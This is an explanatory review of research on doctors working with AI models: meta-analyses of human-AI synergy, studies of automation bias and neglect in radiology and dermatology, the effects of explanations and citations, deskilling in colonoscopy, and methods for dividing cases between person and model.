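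Besides making different errors from the model, the person has to be good at recognising which answer is right when they disagree. In the original example, suppose the doctor keeps her answer in eight of the ten disagreements where she is right and defers to the model in 12 of the 15 where it is right. She gets 20 of the 25 right, and the score is 90. If she defers in only five of those 15, she gets 13 right and the score is 83. She knows just as much about the patients in both versions, but in the second she is worse at recognising when the model is right.

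### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, they kept the 74 that reported the performance of people alone, the model alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes because many tested several conditions.

They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points of accuracy, for example, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

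| Results included | Effect sizes | Synergy (g against the better of the two) | Augmentation (g against the person alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Model better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |

On average, the models helped people, but a person and a model together did worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that favourable results were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

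Decision support belongs in the second row, which covers tasks where participants chose between options or gave a number. In creation tasks, participants produced something open-ended, such as a text. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

The average loss is measured against the better of the person and the model, so it doesn't mean that people made the models worse. The preprint of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* also compares the combination with the model alone, which gives a g of 0.30 with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Against the worse of the two, the combination had a large advantage of 1.14. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether its doctors or its model are more accurate can't choose the better one, but combining them gives some protection against choosing the worse.

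The results also vary widely around the average. Among the 315 results that measured accuracy in decision tasks, the combination beat the better of the two in 140, or 44%. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation in synergy across all the results, and the rest reflects differences between the experiments. Despite these differences, in more than 95% of the systems a person received the model's output and then made the final decision. The average loss is therefore evidence mainly about that arrangement.

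### Hotel reviews and birds

The contrast between the last two rows of the table is the most useful finding for deciding whether to combine a person with a model. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023).

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or name birds. Each worker did one of these tasks, with 30 items. The "AI" was a simulation with a fixed number of errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only three of ten difficult ones, or 73% overall. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. One group worked without it and another saw its answers. A third group saw its answers and, on the difficult items, a note about how often it was wrong on items of that type.

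| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person and model, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

The details of the bird task partly support this. Some of the difficult images showed two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell them apart fairly well on their own, but did significantly worse when they saw the model's answers without the researchers' notes on where it failed. The notes restored their accuracy. A participant who copied the model on the 20 ordinary birds and correctly named eight of the ten difficult ones would score 90%. So the synergy depended on both people's skill with birds and the researchers' notes.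 The evidence for this synergy isn't strong, because the improvement over people working alone was only just significant (p = 0.048).

In the hotel task, the notes did not improve accuracy on the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants knew the model was probably wrong but not whether to override it. But the task had only two possible answers, so if a model is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants scored 69%, but they could have scored 87% without reading any reviews if they had reversed the model's answer whenever a note gave an accuracy below 50% and copied it otherwise.

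The satellite task shows that synergy is not guaranteed even when people are better than the model. People were about 90% accurate on their own, and the model's help made no significant difference.

Part of the pattern in the meta-analysis could also arise without any difference in people's ability to judge advice. Suppose the doctor in the 100-case example accepts the model's answer in 40% of the disagreements where the model is right and in 20% of those where it is wrong. In the disagreements, she keeps eight of her ten correct answers and accepts six of the model's 15, for a total score of 84, one less than the model alone. If their accuracies were swapped, so that she alone was right about 85 patients and the model about 80, the same acceptance rates would have her keep 12 of her 15 correct answers and accept four of the model's ten. Her score would then be 86, one more than she gets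 alone.

A doctor whose skill at judging advice stays the same therefore produces synergy when she performs better than the model and a loss when she doesn't. If this explains much of the pattern, a way of working that once produced synergy could produce losses as models improve, even if people judge the models' advice as well as before.

### The automated update of 2026

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older types of model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI (systems that produce text or images). For this meta-analysis, language models search for papers, decide which qualify and extract the numbers, and the process repeats on a schedule as new studies appear.

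The latest run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them from the experiments in the earlier analysis. All the effect sizes compare the combination with people alone, but only 171, from 54 experiments, also include the model alone, which is needed to test for synergy.

| Meta-analysis | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) |
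| 2026 update | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

A largely separate set of experiments shows the same pattern, which is reassuring. But the larger loss is not good evidence that combinations are getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the figure shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual experiments.

Augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were greater when the person and the model divided the labour, for instance by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had a similar result, but it included only three such experiments, too few to be sure. Dividing the work helps only if each side gets the part it does better. In one of the three experiments, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of a patient's movements and gave the system feedback on individual features, and the system then made the assessment. The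 system was 93% accurate with their feedback and 87% accurate without it, compared with 75% for the therapists. In another, people edited summaries that a model had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote without the model.

The finding about divided labour is still tentative. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for how many they made. If someone tests ten factors that have no effect, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is about 40%. Experiments with divided labour may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having an easier task or a better model.

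The language models may also have made errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. A second language model from a different company agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but the two models could miss some of the same errors.

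The update's most serious limit for critical applications is that it covers only generative AI. It excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so an experiment with the Glasgow-Blatchford score for gastrointestinal bleeding would not qualify. The 2024 analysis remains more relevant to such risk scores.

### Do explanations help?

The two analyses differ on whether showing people the reasons for a model's answer helps. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made almost no difference. Synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and augmentation was 0.62 with them and 0.65 without. They suggested that researchers should pay less attention to explanations. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed more augmentation (p = 0.002), but the researchers report no such link for synergy.

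Generative systems can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to use than the highlighted words or lists of factors that older systems often provide. But greater augmentation doesn't show that people have become better at recognising errors. Suppose an explanation persuades the doctor who scored 83 with the model to accept its answer whenever they disagree. Her score would rise to 85, the same as the model's, but no higher, and she would be no better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

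Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another reason why explanations had so little effect in the 2024 analysis. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can't find out whether a given type of explanation tends to accompany right or wrong answers.

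In experiments with explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but this estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its range of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. None of the 74 studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the result. Berger and colleagues' account is plausible and would be fairly easy to test in a laboratory, but it would be harder to apply in an emergency department, where doctors don't always get such feedback.

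### From the laboratory to critical work

These averages probably underestimate what professionals could achieve. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study consisted of one session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback, whereas a doctor may use the same system for years. Laboratory tasks also tend to remove the doctor's main advantage, which is having information the model lacks. To test a person and a model on the same cases, experimenters usually show both the same image or text.

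Another possible objection is that many participants were crowd workers with nothing at stake, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, the estimate for synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. In the 2026 update, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants, but that comparison concerns augmentation, not synergy.

Other features of laboratory experiments probably make combinations look better than they would be in practice. The simulated model in the bird task was wrong on eight of the 30 items, so participants had many chances to notice its weaknesses. A model good enough for a hospital should make far fewer errors, and a tired doctor may miss the next one after seeing the model be right 200 times in a row.

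Most of the experiments also measured overall accuracy, which counts all errors equally. Suppose the model alone makes 15 errors in 100 cases, sending home five patients who need a bed and admitting ten who don't. The model and a doctor together make 17 errors, missing only two patients who need a bed but admitting 15 who don't. The combination is less accurate, but if missing a patient does as much harm as ten unnecessary admissions, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 60 unnecessary admissions to 35. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including for this reason even when the model is more accurate on average. The hospital should still check whether lowering the model's threshold for admission would prevent the same misses with fewer unnecessary admissions.

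Results vary so much between experiments that a hospital cannot tell from an average whether its own doctors and model together will beat the better of the two. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and she recommends randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

A hospital usually can't let a model make critical decisions alone, but it can use the records it would keep to check its doctors' adjustments to measure how accurate the model would have been by itself. In the example where the doctor defers to the model too rarely, the model alone would be right 85% of the time and the doctor using it 83% of the time. The hospital would need about 3,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is about as many as Alur and colleagues had from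 three hospitals over several years.

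## Why people follow bad advice and reject good advice

A doctor who works with a model can stick to a wrong answer when the model's answer is right, or give up a right answer because the model's is different. Her overall accuracy doesn't show which error she makes more often, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### Appropriate reliance

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows a model's advice, good or bad. It is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

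The table covers the 219 answers for which either the doctor or the model, but not both, was right at first.

| | Doctor followed the advice | Doctor did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 110 (appropriate) | 61 (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong | 17 (over-reliance) | 31 (appropriate) |

The doctors accepted 64% of the good advice and rejected 65% of the bad. Because the model was right in most of these disagreements, rejecting good advice led to 61 wrong answers, while following bad advice led to only 17. The published counts imply that the model alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers.

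Copying would also have meant accepting all 48 of the wrong answers in the bottom row. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad does best to follow a model that is usually right, even though this means following its mistakes too. Following wrong advice is therefore a bias only if the person had other evidence that should have stopped them.

### Bias, anchoring and neglect

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees a model's estimate of 70%, and settles on 55%. If the model's estimates are usually much better than hers, she has adjusted too little and is neglecting good advice, but if they are usually much worse, she has adjusted too much and is showing automation bias. If she would adjust by the same amount in either case, psychologists would call it anchoring, because merely seeing the number shifts her estimate towards it.

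*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports anchoring in pathology. Participants gave the system's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one, and their answers shifted towards it whether or not it was accurate. A doctor can also anchor on her own first impression, which makes her slower to accept good advice.

Neither error requires any special faith in machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explain over-reliance on automation by how people divide their limited attention. If they are right, a busy doctor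 should be more likely to miss a model's error than the same doctor with one patient and no interruptions.

### Mammograms with deliberately wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the BI-RADS scale. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

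| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is very large, but it combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The two effects can't be separated because nobody read these images without a suggestion. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

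In the middle column, radiologists who were shown the right answer still gave a different one about a fifth of the time. The inexperienced readers followed bad advice and rejected good advice in the same session. If both columns refer to the 40 test images, these readers were right about 62% of the time overall and could have reached 70% by copying every suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience seems to protect people against bad advice, though it didn't protect them fully in the mammography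 experiment.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI errors were rare. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those, adopting its error made the pathologist's judgement worse. That is one in ten of the model's errors but only 0.2% of all observations. A hospital should look at both figures, because the first shows how well its doctors catch errors and the second mostly reflects how rarely the model makes them.

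An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen cases to include many errors. Still, a radiologist who treats an unmarked image as probably clear is relying on the model as much as one who accepts a wrong mark.

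### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists in the largest of these experiments mostly had the opposite problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, the latest version of a 2023 working paper) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various medical conditions from chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions as well, some with the patient's clinical history as well, and some with both. The AI had learned from more than 220,000 X-rays and gave its predictions as probabilities. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

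The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though they moved their estimates towards those predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history did help, so the radiologists could use additional information when it came in a familiar form.

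Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how people update their beliefs. In terms of odds (the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent), it says

final odds = (odds from her own reading)^d × (strength of the model's evidence)^b

The strength of the model's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who updates correctly gives a weight of 1 to both her own assessment (d) and the model's evidence (b). Automation bias means that b is larger than d, and automation neglect means that it is smaller. She must also judge the strength of the model's evidence given what she has already seen, a step people tend to skip.

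In the earlier pneumonia example, a shadow on the X-ray, with an evidence strength of nine, raised the doctor's odds from 1:9 (10%) to 1:1 (50%). Counting the model's matching answer as independent evidence multiplied the odds by nine again, to 9:1 (90%). That would be correct if the model had instead found a separate sign that she overlooked. Giving the model's evidence half weight reduces its strength from nine to three, because the weight b is an exponent.

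| What the model responded to | Correct probability | If she counts its evidence in full | If she gives it half weight (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| A separate sign | 90% | 90% | 75% |

Giving the model half weight as a compromise produces the wrong answer in both rows. She becomes too sure when the model repeats what she already knows, and not sure enough when it adds something new. If she treats patients above 70%, counting the same evidence twice leads her to treat the patient in the first row, whom she would have left untreated without the model.

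Agarwal and colleagues prove that neglect, or giving good evidence too little weight, can't make advice harmful on its own, because the person still moves in the right direction. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and one's own, and the radiologists' estimates showed both errors. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports neglect in an experiment where the AI gave recommendations in words instead of probabilities, so the form of the advice probably doesn't fully explain neglect.

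Better instructions don't seem to be enough. The radiologists had read about the AI's performance, seen its output for 50 example patients and learned that it used only the X-ray. In the experiment on product demand, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced their errors by a quarter. But those participants only had to notice that they knew something the algorithm didn't. A radiologist has the much harder task of working out how much of what she sees in an image a neural network has also detected.

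### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's advice comes as fluent text, and doctors often have to ask for it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others.

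So the course did not make them immune. It may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with.

In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians benefited too little from a good model. Fifty physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases with their usual resources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the groups was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have rejected good suggestions, which would count as under-reliance, or they may never have received any because they asked poor questions.

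AI has helped more with detecting cancers and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this is because a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. If that is right, doctors will keep misjudging advice that is hard to check, however well they understand AI in general. None of these trials tested this explanation directly.

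### Eight kinds of information in intensive care

The two-by-two table describes cases where a model gives one answer and the doctor accepts or rejects it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system offers other kinds of information. They observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Depending on the screen, physicians saw some of eight kinds of information, including features that were typical or unusual for similar patients, risk scores, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended plan.

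Merely mentioning a treatment had a large effect. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw such a display considered giving diuretics, and nine of the 12 gave them. Of the six physicians who saw no AI display, one considered giving them.

Physicians examined a patient more closely when the system showed them unusual features. For one patient, the system displayed a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, though a recent scan had shown no current disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this searched the record for other signs, concluded that her heart could handle the fluid, and gave more. Typical features did not visibly influence any of the physicians. Several physicians dropped a plan after learning that hardly any of their colleagues had chosen it, which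 is a weak reason if the colleagues were treating different patients.

Rejected advice could also change the decision. One physician was surprised by a prediction that a patient would do best if the team stopped both fluids and blood pressure drugs. The physician reasoned that a sedative might be lowering the patient's blood pressure, and chose a cautious version of the plan. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations would not have shown this influence.

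The study can't show whether the influence was good, because only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient and experts disagree about how to treat such patients. It does suggest that a system could help by drawing attention to something unusual without recommending anything, and that developers should choose carefully which treatments to list.

### Explanations

Showing doctors a model's reasons is an obvious way to help them tell when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one, which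 might, for example, rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
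|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it isn't good evidence for one. Whether a model helps overall also depends on its share of bad predictions. Without explanations, a loss of 11.3 points on one patient in five would roughly cancel a gain of 2.9 points on the other four.

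Some of the heatmaps did contain evidence of the model's bias. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. The plant physiologists who looked at highlighted images of sugar beet leaves noticed that the network was relying on the background, but they were inspecting a model, while Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. Heatmaps may be more useful for auditing a model than for diagnosing patients with it.

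Citations are a different kind of explanation, since a doctor can read the source and check whether it supports the answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most physicians judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The physicians responded to this:

| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
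| Accepted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations were useful evidence, and with them the physicians gained 93 correct answers and lost 15. But most physicians who had first answered correctly accepted a wrong answer when it came with a plausible citation. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so part of this pattern may arise because doctors who already find an answer convincing read its source more generously.

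Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried to counter such one-sided reading by showing people arguments for both possible answers. Their 192 non-expert participants answered difficult questions with a language model that was right 75% of the time. Reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, losing one percentage point of accuracy on its right answers would cancel a gain of three points on its wrong ones. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

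### Confidence scores and withheld predictions

Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. The radiologists in Agarwal's study were shown these probabilities. This may have helped them use the AI's most confident predictions, but worse performance on uncertain ones cancelled out any benefit.

A stricter version hides the predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in a randomised experiment. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, they chose correctly 55% of the time, but they also failed to treat more of the patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction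 as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the breast-screening readers perhaps did with unmarked images. Clinicians who already used AI in their practice did not show this increase in missed patients, so clinicians may be able to learn what a missing prediction means.

### Deciding first and stopping to think

If a doctor records her own judgement before she sees the model's advice, the advice can't anchor that first judgement. Her hospital can also measure how much she relies on the model by comparing her answers before and after she sees the advice. But answering first doesn't stop her from abandoning a correct answer once she sees the advice. All the physicians in Chanda's study answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

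Few experiments isolate the effect of whether people see AI advice before or after forming their own judgement. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Doctors who decide before seeing the AI's opinion need time for a second look at each case, and they may defend what they have already written. Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the physicians in their study had anchored on their initial diagnoses.

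Doctors may also reconsider a case only superficially, becoming surer of their assessment without looking at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They changed their ratings about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason.

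Reflection prompts, or cognitive forcing functions, are meant to make people think carefully about advice, for instance by delaying it or requiring a decision before it appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, found that these prompts reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In an emergency department, staff who dislike a prompt will probably learn to click through it.

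A controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014), which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites, found that cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not test AI advice, and a prompt on a screen is harder to forget than a habit learned in a course. But reflection can only help someone who has the knowledge to recognise the error. It also makes people slower to accept good advice, so it suits cases where over-reliance does more damage than neglect, but neglect was the larger problem in Chanda's study.

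### Loss of skill

Relying on a model may also change what a doctor can do without it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before and after its introduction. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

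The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

However, the study was observational and did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed, such as the season or the workload. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce the system would have helped rule this out. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasts.

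Even if the AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to a system that alerted them. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, and researchers could distinguish the two by following doctors for some months after they stop using the system. Sánchez searched four databases, most recently in August 2026, and found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

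How much a loss matters depends partly on how often doctors work without the system. Suppose the system raises the detection rate by 12 percentage points when it is on, but using it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. The centre then finds more adenomas overall as long as the system is on for more than a third of examinations. But this calculation leaves out that the endoscopist also looks at the screen to find what the system misses. If she searches less carefully wherever it shows no mark, she will increasingly miss the same adenomas it does, and she will add less even when it is on.

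## Dividing cases between the person and the model

When clinicians review every AI recommendation, an endoscopist may search less carefully and a radiologist may count the same evidence twice. The alternative is deferral, where a rule lets the model decide some cases and sends the rest to a person. Meta-analyses tentatively support this division of labour, but only if each side gets the cases it handles better.

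### When to hand over a case

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100, a doctor is wrong in 8% of cases, and her time costs 2 per case. If she decides, the expected cost is 0.08 × 100 + 2 = 10. If the model decides and has a probability r of being wrong, the expected cost is 100r. The model should therefore hand over any case where its own chance of error is above 10%. In general, it should hand over a case when

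r > h + c/L

where h is the doctor's chance of error, c the cost of her review and L the cost of an error.

Her 8% error rate is an average over all her cases, but she will see only the ones the model hands over. If she is wrong in 20% of the cases that the model finds difficult, handing one over costs 22, and the threshold rises to 22%. If she knows things about those patients that the model doesn't, and is wrong in only 3% of the cases, the threshold falls to 5%.

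A single threshold can also be right for some kinds of case and wrong for others. In this invented example, the doctor is still wrong in 8% of the 1,000 cases overall.

| Type of case | Number | Model wrong | Doctor wrong | Cost per case if the model decides | Cost per case if the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 2% | 4% | 2 | 6 |
| Unusual history | 200 | 20% | 10% | 20 | 12 |
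| Blurred image | 100 | 25% | 32% | 25 | 34 |

The 10% threshold hands over the last two groups, for a total cost of 7,200. That is better than leaving everything to the model (7,900) or to the doctor (10,000). But the doctor is even worse than the model at reading blurred images, so handing over only the unusual histories reduces the cost to 6,300. (If someone can retake the blurred images, that may be better still.)

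With this division there are 59 errors, compared with 79 for the model alone and 80 for the doctor alone, so it achieves synergy. Nobody could have found this division from the two overall error rates, which are almost the same. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) cites a "no free lunch" theorem, under which a rule that uses only the overall accuracy of the person and the model generally can't achieve synergy.

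### Training the model and the rule together

Developers can add a threshold to a finished model. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel instead proposed learning to defer, which trains the model together with the rule for handing over cases. In simplified form, the loss for each training case is

loss = (1 − s) × model's loss + s × (doctor's loss + review cost)

where s is the probability that the rule hands the case over. If the doctor is good at unusual histories, training raises s for those patients, and the model's mistakes on them then hardly count. The algorithm can use the model's limited capacity to get better at the cases it will keep. The resulting model may be less accurate over all patients than one trained in the ordinary way, yet work better with this doctor. Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated decision makers, so their experiments don't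 show how real people would respond to the cases they received.

Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat "defer" as one more answer that the model can give. Ignoring the cost of review, their basic loss is

loss = −log p(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Suppose that among patients with a certain record, 55% have pneumonia, 30% have heart failure and 15% have something else, and that the expert diagnoses 70% of them correctly. The loss is smallest when the model's outputs for pneumonia, heart failure, "something else" and "defer" are in the proportions 55 : 30 : 15 : 70. When these are scaled to add up to 100%, pneumonia gets 32% and "defer" gets 41%, so the model defers these patients to the expert. If the expert were right about only 50% of them, pneumonia would get 37% and "defer" 33%, and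 the model would diagnose them itself. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss therefore produces the best division of cases, which earlier training methods did not guarantee.

### A short list instead of one answer

A model can also narrow down the possible answers and leave the final choice to a person. It can do this with a prediction set, a list of answers that includes the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Developers usually build these sets with a method called conformal prediction.

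Suppose they have 99 past patients with known diagnoses, none of whom the model saw in training. They note the probability the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis and rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 15%, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. For example, if the model gives a patient 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for a blood clot and 5% for everything else combined, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. As long as new patients resemble the past ones, lists made this way will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

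The length of the list shows the doctor how uncertain the model is. In a randomised trial with online participants, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with such lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee.

However, the 90% is an average over all patients. If one patient in ten has a rare disease, the list could include the correct diagnosis for 94% of the others but only 54% of those with the rare disease. When the correct diagnosis is missing, a doctor who has to choose from the list can't be right, and one who may go beyond it has to notice the omission.

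### Automation, assistance or delegation

For each case, a hospital can let the model decide (automation), let a person decide after seeing the model's prediction (assistance), or let a person decide without seeing it (delegation). In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky choose among these by measuring how people perform at each level of the AI's confidence, so they don't need a theory of how people think. The accuracy figures below are invented.

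| Model's confidence | Model alone | Person alone | Person who sees the prediction | Best choice, ignoring the cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 90% | 95% | Automation |
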